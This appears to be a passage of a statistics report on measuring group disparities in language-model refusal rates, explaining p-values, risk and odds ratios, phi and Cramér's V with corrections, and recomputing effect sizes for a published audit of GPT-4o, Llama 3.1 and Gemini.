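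Even if the rates differ, the gap may be far too small for any realistic audit to detect. If Berkson's 200,000 observations were split between two groups whose refusal rates are near 50 percent and differ by a tenth of a percentage point, the test would be significant only about 7 percent of the time. Detecting a gap of a hundredth of a point with 80 percent power would take about 390 million prompts per group. Berkson was right that with a large enough sample the test will reject any false null hypothesis, but 200,000 observations are not always enough.

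Models respond to changes in wording that have nothing to do with the group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 919 medical questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9 percent of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence instead changed it 14.1 percent of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable. These were changes of answer rather than refusals, and they don't necessarily favour one gender. But if wording in a refusal audit has even a small net effect in one direction, enough prompts will make that effect statistically significant.

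### Direction and precision

Defenders of p-values accept that larger samples can make p-values smaller, but they dispute that this is a flaw. Lew (2013), in *To P or not to P*, points out that a large sample reliably gives a small p-value only when the null hypothesis is false, in which case doubting it is correct. Lew quotes Hurlbert and Lombardi, who mock the fear of large samples as the "fallacy of the obese n". In their view, the supposed danger is only that a researcher will establish the sign and size of a small effect with great confidence. Lew concedes that a small p-value can mislead if the researcher doesn't report the effect size and sample size with it.

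The 50 and 51 percent example supports this defence. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data. With 2,000 prompts per group, it runs from −2.1 to 4.1 percentage points, so the auditor can't tell which group the model refuses more. With 20,000, it runs from 0.02 to 1.98 points, which barely excludes zero. With 100,000, it runs from 0.56 to 1.44 points. The largest audit has the smallest p-value and the best evidence that the gap is small. Shalizi recommends always reporting such an interval because it distinguishes a tiny effect measured precisely from one hardly measured. With more than two groups, the auditor also needs the adjusted residuals to see which groups the model refuses more.

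Even after chance is ruled out, a difference may have other explanations, such as the labelling errors mentioned earlier, and a very large sample makes the test sensitive to slight biases. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) describes an experiment in which a supposed psychic tried to influence a balanced stream of zeros and ones. Of 104,490,000 trials, 50.018 percent were successes, which gives a p-value of 0.0003. A very slight imbalance in the equipment would produce the same result.

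The psychic experiment also shows that statisticians can disagree about whether such data count against the null hypothesis. A Bayesian calculation favours exactly 50 percent by a factor of 12 if the alternative treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Most of those rates are far from 50 percent and fit the data very poorly. That alternative makes little sense for an auditor who expects any gap to be small, and a narrower one could reverse the result.

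Another response is to make the threshold stricter as N grows, as the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed in 1958. In 1982, I. J. Good suggested multiplying the p-value by √(N/100), up to a maximum of 0.5. With 20,000 prompts per group, this raises the p-value from 0.046 to 0.5. With 100,000, the adjusted value is still about 0.0003, because the evidence for a one-point gap is strong. An auditor can't use this kind of adjustment to determine whether a one-point gap matters.

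Spanos instead asks how large a discrepancy the data support. With 100,000 prompts per group, they strongly support a gap of more than half a percentage point but not one of more than 1.5 points. An auditor who has set a tolerance in advance can test whether the gap exceeds that tolerance rather than zero.

### When the auditor chooses N

The budget determines N in a model audit, whereas a medical study is limited by how many patients researchers can recruit. Another thousand prompts may cost very little. Two auditors could find the same one-point gap in the same model and reach opposite conclusions about statistical significance because one sent 2,000 prompts per group and the other sent 100,000. Repeating a prompt also raises N, but it adds less information than writing a new one.

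Auditors can choose the number of prompts, which makes it easy to obtain a preferred result. A developer who wants to report no significant disparity can run a small audit, and a critic who wants to report one can run a huge audit. An auditor can also keep adding prompts until the p-value falls below 0.05. Even if the groups don't differ, checking after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false positive from 5 to about 14 percent. To avoid these problems, the auditor can choose the smallest gap worth detecting and calculate the number of prompts needed before starting. For a gap of 5 percentage points near a refusal rate of 50 percent, 80 percent power requires about 1,570 prompts per group.

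Companies that run experiments on their users work with similar sample sizes. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes a LinkedIn system that uses chi-square tests to check whether one experiment has disturbed another. With tens of thousands of users, even a trivial imbalance gives a very small p-value, so the system raises a flag only if the p-value is below its threshold and Cramér's V, a measure of effect size, is above 0.01. It flagged about 4 percent of the documented analyses.

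*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) examines how group size affects significance in a fairness audit. The researchers generated artificial patients for 16 diseases, trained models to predict who had each disease, and compared the models' error rates across groups defined by 15 attributes, such as race, income and age. For each attribute, they counted the diseases in which the gap was significant. They used permutation tests instead of chi-square tests, but the size of the gap and the sample size affect significance in the same way.

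The rank correlation between this count and the size of the gap was 0.56, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. When Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its own minimum detectable effect, the correlation rose to 0.78. With only 15 attributes, both correlations are uncertain, but individual cases show why the adjustment helps:

| Attribute | Average gap | Minimum detectable effect | Patients with the disease in the smallest group | Diseases with a significant gap |
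|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.274 | 0.60 | 9 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 0.16 | 123 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 0.33 | 30 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 0.095 | 0.17 | 112 | 16 of 16 |

The gap between racial groups was larger than the gap by food security but was significant less often, because the data had five racial groups and the smallest contained very few patients with the disease. The age gap was never significant, but the audit could reliably detect only a gap about three times that size, so Roy and colleagues don't conclude that the models treated all ages alike.

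They describe 12 of the 15 attributes as underpowered because the observed gap was smaller than the minimum detectable effect. That label is too strict for some of them. The disability gap, for example, was only about half its minimum detectable effect, yet it was significant for every disease. The formula uses only the smallest group and assumes the same base rate for every attribute. It therefore roughly ranks how much evidence the audit has about each gap, but it is a poor cutoff for deciding which gaps the audit can detect.

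## Measures of how large a refusal disparity is

Effect sizes measure how large a disparity is and, unlike the chi-square statistic, are designed not to grow with sample size. There are several, and the choice of measure can change which of two models appears to treat groups more unequally.

*VISTA*, the audit of six models that read images and text, provides a real case. Its researchers generated 10 pictures of people from each of five groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and White), varying the person's gender, age and surroundings. They paired every picture with 10 prompts, such as "Describe this person" and "What kind of personality might this person have?", and ran each pair 10 times, which gave 1,000 responses per group for each model. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was blank, made a general statement about not judging people by appearance, or explicitly declined.

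Qwen2-VL's refusal rate was highest for Asian people (50.8 percent) and lowest for Black people (35.4 percent). GPT-4o-mini's rate was also highest for Asian people (1.6 percent), but lowest for Middle Eastern people (0.8 percent).

### Comparing two groups

Suppose a model refuses *a* requests about one group and answers *b*, and refuses *c* requests about another group and answers *d*. The groups have n₁ = a + b and n₂ = c + d requests, so their refusal rates are p₁ = a/n₁ and p₂ = c/n₂.

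The risk difference is p₁ − p₂. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often illness or death.) For Qwen2-VL it is 15.4 percentage points, so in every 100 requests about each group, the model refuses about 15 more when the person is Asian. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With only a handful of refusals, this formula is unreliable, and Newcombe's method, which combines a separate interval for each rate, works better.

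The risk ratio is p₁/p₂. Qwen2-VL's is 1.44, so the model refuses requests about Asian people 44 percent more often. Ratios vary more evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the interval comes from multiplying and dividing the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √[1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂])

The odds ratio compares refusals per answer instead of refusals per request. Its formula is (a/b)/(c/d). Qwen2-VL gave 1.03 refusals per answer for Asian people and 0.55 for Black people, and the ratio of these is 1.88. For the interval, the auditor multiplies and divides by

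exp(1.96 × √[1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d])

Both ratios are either zero or undefined if one group has no refusals. A common workaround is to add 0.5 to every cell, but the result then depends heavily on the amount added.

The fourth measure in the table below, phi, is the correlation between group and refusal.

| Measure (95% interval) | Qwen2-VL: Asian 50.8%, Black 35.4% | GPT-4o-mini: Asian 1.6%, Middle Eastern 0.8% |
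|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 15.4 points (11.1 to 19.7) | 0.8 points (−0.2 to 1.8) |
| Risk ratio | 1.44 (1.29 to 1.59) | 2.00 (0.86 to 4.65) |
| Odds ratio | 1.88 (1.57 to 2.25) | 2.02 (0.86 to 4.73) |
| Phi | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.20) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.08) |

These intervals treat the 1,000 responses for each group as independent. Those responses come from only 10 pictures and 10 prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

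Qwen2-VL's disparity is about 19 times as large as GPT-4o-mini's by risk difference, but GPT-4o-mini's is larger by risk ratio. Part of this conflict is noise, because GPT-4o-mini's ratio comes from 16 refusals against 8 and its interval includes 1, which would mean equal refusal rates. The two measures would still disagree if an auditor sent ten times as many independent prompts and found the same rates. The ratio's interval would then run from about 1.5 to 2.6, and GPT-4o-mini would really refuse one group about twice as often as another, although the difference would be only 8 refusals per 1,000 requests.

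The ranking by ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Qwen2-VL answered 64.6 percent of requests about Black people and 49.2 percent of those about Asian people, a ratio of 1.31. GPT-4o-mini's answer rates were 99.2 and 98.4 percent, a ratio of 1.01. When the auditor counts answers, Qwen2-VL has the larger disparity by both ratio and difference.

The odds ratio avoids this problem, because swapping refusals and answers turns 1.88 into 1/1.88. Logistic regression also produces it, so it is common in audits that adjust for several factors at once. Its weakness is that readers mistake it for a risk ratio. The two are close when refusals are rare. For refusal rates of 1 and 3 percent, the risk ratio is 3 and the odds ratio is 3.06. They diverge as refusals become common. For rates of 80 and 95 percent, the odds ratio is 4.75, but the model refuses the second group only 1.19 times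 as often as the first.

### Phi when refusals are rare

Phi combines the four counts of a two-by-two table into one number:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[n₁ × n₂ × (a + c) × (b + d)]

The phi coefficient (φ) is the correlation between group and outcome when each is coded as 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the refusal rates are equal. Its absolute value equals √(χ²/N). When phi is small, its 95% confidence interval is roughly φ ± 1.96/√N. For two groups of equal size with an average refusal rate p, phi is the risk difference divided by 2√[p(1 − p)].

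Suppose a model refuses 1 percent of harmless requests from one group of users and 3 percent from another, three times the rate. Phi is 0.02/(2 × 0.14) = 0.07. Phi is also 0.07 for refusal rates of 50 and 57 percent, although the higher rate is then only 14 percent above the lower one.

With 1,000 prompts per group, 10 refusals in one group and 30 in the other would be good evidence of a difference. The p-value is 0.001, and the interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.5 to 6.1. Reporting only phi would make this threefold disparity look negligible.

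Phi is small when refusals are rare because the overall refusal rate limits how large it can be. For two groups of equal size and an overall refusal rate p of at most 50 percent, phi reaches its maximum of √[p/(1 − p)] when one group receives all the refusals. At an overall rate of 2 percent, the maximum is 0.14. An auditor who only counts a phi of at least 0.3 as a disparity will never find one between two equal groups if the model refuses fewer than about 8 percent of requests, even if every refusal falls on the same group.

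### Cramér's V when one group stands out

Cramér's V, which the statistician Harald Cramér published in 1946, extends phi to tables with more groups or outcomes. For r groups and c outcomes,

V = √[χ² / (N × min(r − 1, c − 1))]

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. Chi-square can't exceed N × min(r − 1, c − 1), so V runs from 0 to 1. In a two-by-two table it equals the size of phi.

V is easiest to interpret when there are two outcomes. If the groups are equal in size, V is the standard deviation of their refusal rates divided by √[p(1 − p)], where p is the overall refusal rate. For the three-group audit with rates of 70, 80 and 90 percent, the standard deviation is 8.2 points and √(0.8 × 0.2) is 0.4, so V is 0.20. V² is the share of the variation in outcomes that group membership accounts for, here 4 percent.

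A 95% confidence interval for V uses the noncentral chi-square distribution. The auditor finds the noncentrality parameters that would put the observed chi-square at the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles, divides each by N × min(r − 1, c − 1), and takes the square root. *Association measures*, in the documentation for the R package DescTools, cites a 2003 book by M. J. Smithson on such intervals. V is 0.11 for Qwen2-VL's five groups, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.14, and 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini, with an interval from 0 to 0.04.

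Because V averages over all the groups, it can hide a single outlier. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of requests about each of 20 groups and 95 percent of requests about one other group, and an auditor sends 800 prompts per group. If the observed rates match exactly, chi-square is 110 with 20 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is far below 0.0001, but V is only 0.08. If the prompts are harmless, the model answers legitimate requests about the outlier only a quarter as often as those about any other group.

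In a table with just two of these groups, one at 80 percent and one at 95, V would be 0.23. In general, if one of k equal-sized groups differs from the rest by a gap δ, then

V = δ × √(k − 1) / (k × √[p(1 − p)])

When k is large, V shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. Adding groups that the model treats alike therefore lowers V, even though the model's treatment of the group it treats differently hasn't changed.

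V would also be about 0.08 if the model refused 77.5 percent of the time for 10 groups and 84 percent of the time for the other 11. The auditor needs the individual rates or the adjusted residuals to tell these cases apart. In the outlier example, the unusual group has an adjusted residual of 10.5.

### Correcting V for noise

V can also be too large. Suppose a model treats every group alike, and an auditor sends it 50 prompts for each of 21 groups and sorts the responses into three outcomes. The table has 40 degrees of freedom, so chi-square averages about 40. N is 1,050 and min(r − 1, c − 1) is 2, so a typical V is √(40/2,100) = 0.14. That is larger than the V for Qwen2-VL, whose refusal rates do seem to differ.

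Dividing chi-square by N removes the growth with sample size that a real difference causes, but it doesn't remove the contribution of chance. When there are more groups than outcomes, chance alone produces a Cramér's V of about √[(r − 1)/N], where r is the number of groups. With many equal-sized groups, this is close to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts per group. Keeping the contribution of chance below 0.05 therefore takes about 400 independent prompts per group.

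Bergsma, in *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, offers a simple remedy. (Tschuprow's T is a close relative of V that divides by √[(r − 1)(c − 1)] instead.) If the groups don't differ, χ²/N averages (r − 1)(c − 1)/(N − 1). The correction subtracts this amount and replaces any negative result with zero:

corrected χ²/N = max(0, χ²/N − (r − 1)(c − 1)/(N − 1))

The bias correction for Cramér's V also shrinks the table's dimensions slightly, replacing r with r − (r − 1)²/(N − 1) and c with c − (c − 1)²/(N − 1). The corrected V is √[(corrected χ²/N) / (m − 1)], where m is the smaller of the two new dimensions.

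If chi-square in the 21-group audit were 40, the corrected V would be 0. If it were 60, the correction would lower V from 0.17 to 0.10. Because the correction sets negative values to zero but keeps positive ones, the corrected V still averages slightly more than zero when the groups don't differ. In Bergsma's simulations, the correction improved on plain V for every table larger than two-by-two, most of all for large tables with small samples. The two versions performed about equally well for two-by-two tables.

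The correction assumes independent responses, so it removes too little noise when responses are related. In *GEMCo*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) measured the noise directly. They created 86 German counselling conversations that other researchers can use in place of 124 confidential ones, and compared how often different types of statement occurred in the two sets. To see what V would be without any real difference, they repeatedly split the confidential conversations into random halves and compared the halves.

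With 9 types of counsellor statement, V was 0.10 between the random halves and 0.16 between the created and confidential conversations. With 38 types, V was 0.20 and 0.23. The halves are smaller than the full sets, so the V between them somewhat overstates the noise, but most of the 0.23 could still be noise. Steigerwald and colleagues kept each conversation whole when they split the data, so the comparison accounts for the similarity of statements within a conversation.

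### The largest gap between groups

The largest gap is the highest refusal rate minus the lowest. It is easy to understand and doesn't hide an outlier. In the example of 20 groups at 80 percent and one at 95, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points, no matter how many similar groups the auditor adds.

The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates can overstate the real disparity because the auditor picks the two extreme groups after seeing the data. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of requests about each of 21 groups, and an auditor sends 800 independent prompts per group. Each observed rate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/800) = 1.4 percentage points. By chance alone, the expected gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is 3.78 standard errors, or 5.3 points. The gap would exceed 7 points in about one audit in 20.

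Even when all groups are treated equally, the expected gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates grows with the number of groups, from 1.13 standard errors for 2 groups to 2.33 for 5 and 3.08 for 10. A larger gap among 21 nationalities than between 2 genders may therefore reflect only the larger number of groups. With 50 prompts per group instead of 800, the expected gap among 21 such groups is 21 percentage points.

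In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show that this problem affects many fairness measures. They simulated classifiers whose accuracy varied between groups, dividing 5,000 people equally among 5 to 150 groups. The largest gap in accuracy, the ratio of the highest accuracy to the lowest, and four other summary measures all overstated the true differences. Refusal rates are proportions too, so measures of the disparity between them have the same bias.

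They recommend using the variance of the group rates instead, because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the variance of the observed rates equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. Subtracting an estimate of the second term gives an unbiased estimate of the true variance. In the example of 21 equally treated groups, the observed variance and the amount subtracted would both average about 0.0002, so the corrected estimate would average zero.

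Confidence intervals for the variance need more care. A common method is the bootstrap, which redraws each group's responses at random from the observed ones, recalculates the measure each time, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results. But the observed rates already contain noise, and redrawing adds a second dose of it. Subtracting the noise once leaves the estimates too high, so Lum and colleagues subtract it twice. They tested this on 100 groups of 50 people:

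| Method | Intervals containing the true variance: all groups equal | Intervals containing the true variance: true rates from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 15.4% |
| Noise subtracted once | 0% | 67.6% |
| Noise subtracted twice | 99.7% | 94.9% |

The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and examined how often it correctly identified high earners in each racial and age group. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by both race and age, but both corrected intervals included zero.

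For the largest gap, the auditor can use confidence intervals wide enough to cover every pair of groups at once. Five groups make 10 pairs, so the Bonferroni correction replaces 1.96 with 2.81 in the confidence interval formula for the risk difference. Qwen2-VL's gap of 15.4 points then has an interval from 9.3 to 21.5 points.

Applying these measures to all six models in *VISTA* separates the real gaps from the ones that chance could explain. (Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision has nothing to do with the phi coefficient.)

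| Model | Lowest and highest refusal rates | Largest gap (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) | Risk ratio | V | Corrected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 49.1% and 64.7% | 15.6 | 3.6 | 1.32 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.4% and 50.8% | 15.4 | 3.6 | 1.44 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1.2% and 2.2% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.83 | 0.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% and 1.6% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0 |
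| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.6% and 1.4% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| InternVL2 | 0.2% and 0.6% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0 |

Ranking the models by risk ratio reverses their order by largest gap, apart from one tie. InternVL2 has the highest ratio, but it is based on 6 refusals in one group and 2 in another. The gaps for the last four models are about what chance would produce if each model had the same underlying refusal rate for all five groups. Only Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2-VL show a disparity that chance is unlikely to explain, and their gaps persisted when the researchers used real photographs instead of generated pictures.

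The abstract of *VISTA* describes refusal rates "varying from 0 to 65% across groups". That range compares the lowest rate of one model with the highest rate of another. Within a single model, the largest gap is 15.6 percentage points.

### Where 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 come from

The effect size w equals √(χ²/N). Researchers often call a w of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, using labels from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Cohen (1988) wrote *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* for researchers planning their sample sizes. In 1962 he had used similar labels to survey a psychology journal, and found that its studies had, on average, a 48 percent chance of detecting a medium effect.

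The first edition of Cohen's book used an index called e for chi-square tests. He later replaced it with its square root, w, partly to make "small", "medium" and "large" consistent with his definitions for other tests. The values for these labels are therefore conventions for comparing studies in behavioural science. They don't determine how much unequal treatment is acceptable, which is a policy choice.

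The labels can be misleading for refusals. With two equal groups and an overall refusal rate of 50 percent, a small effect means rates of 45 and 55 percent, a medium one 35 and 65, and a large one 25 and 75. Few auditors would call a 10-point gap small if it affected access to a service. At an overall rate of 2 percent, a small effect means rates of 0.6 and 3.4 percent, so the model refuses one group almost six times as often. Qwen2-VL's V of 0.11 also counts as small.

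The thresholds apply to w, and V equals w only when the smaller dimension of the table is two. This is true of any audit with two outcomes, however many groups there are. In other tables, V = w/√min(r − 1, c − 1), so the thresholds for V are smaller by the same factor. For an audit with three or more groups and three outcomes, they are 0.07, 0.21 and 0.35.

Le Jeune and colleagues follow this rule in StereoTales. They calculate V with Bergsma's correction and keep a table only if V is at least 0.3/√min(r − 1, c − 1), which corresponds to a medium effect. In those tables, they look for pairs of traits that occur together at least twice as often as they would if unrelated.

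These filters suit a search for strong associations in a large collection of stories, but they would work badly for refusals. The table with one group at 95 percent and 20 groups at 80 percent has a V of 0.08, so an auditor using the first filter would discard it before looking at individual groups. The second filter would also miss the outlier, because when a model refuses about 80 percent of all requests, no group's refusal rate can be more than 1.25 times the overall rate.

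In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) checked whether simulated flight data matched the intended distributions. With 1.97 million rows, chi-square tests gave tiny p-values even for a variable that was almost perfectly distributed, so they used Cramér's V instead. They treat values below 0.1 as an excellent match and values from 0.1 to 0.2 as a good one.

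They define V for this purpose as √(χ²/N), the same as w, and report 0.0013 for the well-distributed variable. By that definition, chi-square is N × V², or at most about 3.3, while chance alone would give an average of 99 with the 100 bins they used. A chi-square that small can't produce a tiny p-value. The numbers make sense if the software divided chi-square by 99 (the number of bins minus one) as well as by N.

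The extra division hardly matters for the well-distributed variable, because w would still be only about 0.013 without it, but it matters a great deal for the aircraft's relative altitude. Stefani and colleagues report a V of 0.17 for altitude and rate the match as good, although it fails by another measure they used, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without the extra division, the value would be about 1.7, more than three times Cohen's threshold for a large effect, and both measures would indicate a poor match.

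Steigerwald and colleagues instead divide the thresholds by √(k − 1), where k is the number of statement types, and describe this as deliberately stricter. The resulting thresholds are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.18 for 9 types, and about 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06 for 66. Cohen's conversion would leave the thresholds unchanged, because they compare two sets of conversations and V therefore equals w.

A low threshold is strict for some claims and lenient for others. Steigerwald and colleagues want to show that their created conversations resemble the confidential ones, so a lower threshold is stricter for them. Le Jeune and colleagues want to show that models associate certain traits, so a higher threshold is more cautious. Similarly, a lower threshold is stricter for an auditor who reports that a model treats groups alike, and a higher one is stricter for an auditor who reports a disparity.

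With k as the number of groups, the stricter rule gives thresholds of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.11 for small, medium and large effects when there are 21 groups and two outcomes. The outlier table's V of 0.08 then counts as a medium effect instead of falling below small, because the rule lowers the thresholds at almost the same rate as additional groups dilute V. But the rule doesn't allow for noise. With 50 prompts for each of 21 equally treated groups, a typical uncorrected V of 0.14 would count as a large effect, so an auditor who uses these thresholds should apply Bergsma's correction first.

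## An audit of 41 groups recomputed with effect sizes

Khorramrouz and Levy published 16 chi-square tests with degrees of freedom but without effect sizes. Fifteen are significant. Since every group received the same 800 templates, a reader can calculate Cramér's V for each test and see which differences are large.

### How the audit worked

The templates come from WildGuardMix, a public dataset that includes harmful prompts. One template is a request for a dialogue in which characters belittle a group, and another is a request for a news report blaming the group for global conflicts. Khorramrouz and Levy filled each template with the names of 21 nationalities, 10 religions, 5 genders and 5 sexual orientations, which makes 41 groups and 32,800 prompts.

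They sent the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini came with a separate safety filter, so they tested it twice, once with the filter off and once with the filter blocking only text it rated most likely to be harmful. Each of these four set-ups has one test for each of the four attributes.

They ran every prompt only once per set-up because of the cost. They also kept the default settings, which make word choice partly random, so a second run would have produced somewhat different counts.

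They sorted the responses into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. A keyword filter first caught stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", and each model then classified its own remaining responses. Human annotators agreed with about 92 percent of the labels overall, but with a much smaller share of the partial refusals. In the random sample they checked, 86 percent of responses were refusals, about 10 percent partial refusals and 4 percent compliance. At those rates, a group with 800 responses would have about 30 compliant ones, enough for the chi-square approximation.

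Khorramrouz and Levy also measured the length of refusals, using only templates that a model refused for every group within an attribute. On average, the models wrote longer refusals when the target was men than when it was any other gender. They also tested combinations of identities on GPT-4o and Llama, and the refusal rates for combined groups differed from those for the individual groups. The 16 chi-square tests don't cover either analysis.

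The paper first appeared in 2025 and was published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. By then, two of its three models were out of ordinary use. Google shut down Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, so nobody can repeat that part of the audit. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, although developers could still use it. The results are therefore a worked example of how to read an audit, not a description of current chatbots.

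### Effect sizes for the 16 tests

The first five columns of the table below are from Khorramrouz and Levy. The last column is this report's calculation, which applies the formulas for V and its confidence interval to their chi-square values, assuming 800 responses per group. With three outcomes and at least five groups, the formula is V = √[χ² / (2N)]. N is 4,000 for gender and for sexual orientation, 16,800 for nationality, and 8,800 for religion, where the degrees of freedom imply eleven groups instead of ten.

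| Model | Attribute | χ² | df | p-value | V (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Gender | 867.48 | 8 | <0.001 | 0.33 (0.31 to 0.35) |
| Gemini 1.5, filter on | Gender | 621.66 | 8 | <0.001 | 0.28 (0.26 to 0.30) |
| Llama 3.1 | Religion | 1269.28 | 20 | <0.001 | 0.27 (0.25 to 0.28) |
| Llama 3.1 | Nationality | 1702.40 | 40 | <0.001 | 0.23 (0.21 to 0.23) |
| Gemini 1.5, filter on | Nationality | 1615.29 | 40 | <0.001 | 0.22 (0.21 to 0.23) |
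| Llama 3.1 | Sexual orientation | 369.62 | 8 | <0.001 | 0.21 (0.19 to 0.23) |
| Gemini 1.5, filter on | Religion | 700.81 | 20 | <0.001 | 0.20 (0.18 to 0.21) |
| Gemini 1.5, filter off | Gender | 293.34 | 8 | <0.001 | 0.19 (0.17 to 0.21) |
| GPT-4o | Religion | 615.77 | 20 | <0.001 | 0.19 (0.17 to 0.20) |
| GPT-4o | Nationality | 944.15 | 40 | <0.001 | 0.17 (0.15 to 0.17) |
| Gemini 1.5, filter on | Sexual orientation | 206.77 | 8 | <0.001 | 0.16 (0.14 to 0.18) |
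| Gemini 1.5, filter off | Nationality | 839.31 | 40 | <0.001 | 0.16 (0.14 to 0.17) |
| Gemini 1.5, filter off | Religion | 316.74 | 20 | <0.001 | 0.13 (0.12 to 0.15) |
| GPT-4o | Sexual orientation | 120.16 | 8 | <0.001 | 0.12 (0.10 to 0.14) |
| Gemini 1.5, filter off | Sexual orientation | 80.91 | 8 | <0.001 | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.12) |
| GPT-4o | Gender | 10.87 | 8 | 0.209 | 0.04 (0 to 0.05) |

The intervals treat the responses as independent, which is not quite right because the audit used each template for every group. The values of V depend only weakly on the assumed number of responses. If a tenth of the responses were missing, V would be about 5 percent higher, which would raise Llama's 0.33 for gender to 0.35. Bergsma's correction for noise lowers most of the values by 0.005 or less, but it halves GPT-4o's value for gender, from 0.037 to 0.019.

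Fifteen of the p-values are given only as "<0.001", so they can't show which differences are larger. V for those 15 results ranges from 0.10 to 0.33. By Cohen's conventions, adjusted for three outcomes, six of the effects are medium and nine are small.

With 800 templates, a V as small as about 0.04 was enough for statistical significance. The critical value of chi-square corresponds to a V of 0.044 for gender and sexual orientation, 0.042 for religion and 0.041 for nationality. If a model refused 86 percent of prompts overall and refused at the same rate for four genders, a V of 0.04 would mean that its refusal rate for the fifth gender differed from the others by about 5 percentage points.

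The 15 significant results are well above that bar. The weakest is Gemini's result for sexual orientation with the filter off, and an audit with only 165 templates would have had 80 percent power to detect a difference of that size. All 15 also remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 16 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.003. The p-value for the weakest is about 3 in 100 trillion.

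### The largest chi-square is not the largest effect

Llama's test for nationality has the largest chi-square, 1,702, but three other results have a higher V. Llama's chi-square for gender is about half as large, at 867, yet its V is 0.33, compared with 0.23 for nationality. The nationality table has 4.2 times as many responses. If the gender table had been that large with its own proportions unchanged, its chi-square would have been about 3,640.

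Llama's most unequal treatment may not have been by gender, even though V is higher for gender than for nationality. Adding groups that a model treats alike lowers V, and there are 21 nationalities but only 5 genders. Suppose that one group in each table accounts for the whole effect, that the overall refusal rate is 86 percent, and that partial refusals make up the same share of the remaining responses for every group. Llama's V for gender would then require a gap of about 40 percentage points between that group's refusal rate and the others', while its lower V for nationality would require a gap of about 52 points.

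These gaps are only illustrative, because Llama complied about twice as often as the other models, so its refusal rate was probably below 86 percent, and its differences between nationalities were probably spread over several groups. But they show why V is a poor guide to whether nationality or gender affects a model's refusals more. To find that out, an auditor should compare the refusal rates themselves.

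V is more useful for comparing models on the same attribute, because the number of groups doesn't change. Llama has the highest V for all four attributes, followed by Gemini with the filter on. GPT-4o has the lowest for gender, and Gemini with the filter off has the lowest for the other three. A difference in V can still partly reflect a difference in overall refusal rates, since the refusal rates of a model that refuses nearly everything can't differ much between groups.

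V also covers all three outcomes, so it would be above zero if a model refused every group equally often but added disclaimers to its abusive texts about only some groups. The chi-square values alone don't show how much of each effect comes from outright refusals.

### What the filter changed

Khorramrouz and Levy report that changing Gemini's filter setting did not significantly affect the distribution of response types, but the differences between groups were larger with the filter on. For every attribute, chi-square was between 1.9 and 2.6 times as large, V was 0.06 to 0.09 higher, and the intervals for the two settings don't overlap.

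Both findings can be true. Suppose a model refuses 85 percent of prompts about each of two equally large groups, and a new setting changes the rates to 80 and 90 percent. The overall rate is still 85 percent, but there is now a 10-point gap. An auditor who checks only the overall rate would conclude that the setting makes no difference.

The filter may have blocked more text about some groups than about others. But with only one run at each setting, something else that changed between the runs could also be responsible. An auditor could have told these explanations apart by repeating each setting several times, but the model is no longer available.

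### Eleven religions or ten?

Khorramrouz and Levy list ten religions, but the 20 degrees of freedom in their religion tests imply eleven. Their analysis of refusal length provides another way to check the count. For each model and attribute, they give the number of prompts left after keeping only the templates that the model refused for every group, which must be a multiple of the number of groups.

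| Set-up | Prompts about religion | Divided by 10 | Divided by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,610 | 561 | 510 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3,608 | 360.8 | 328 |
| Gemini 1.5, filter off | 5,973 | 597.3 | 543 |
| Gemini 1.5, filter on | 4,939 | 493.9 | 449 |

All four numbers are divisible by 11 and only one is divisible by 10, so the religion data seem to have had eleven labels. The extra label may be "Jewish people", which Khorramrouz and Levy tried as an alternative to "Jews".

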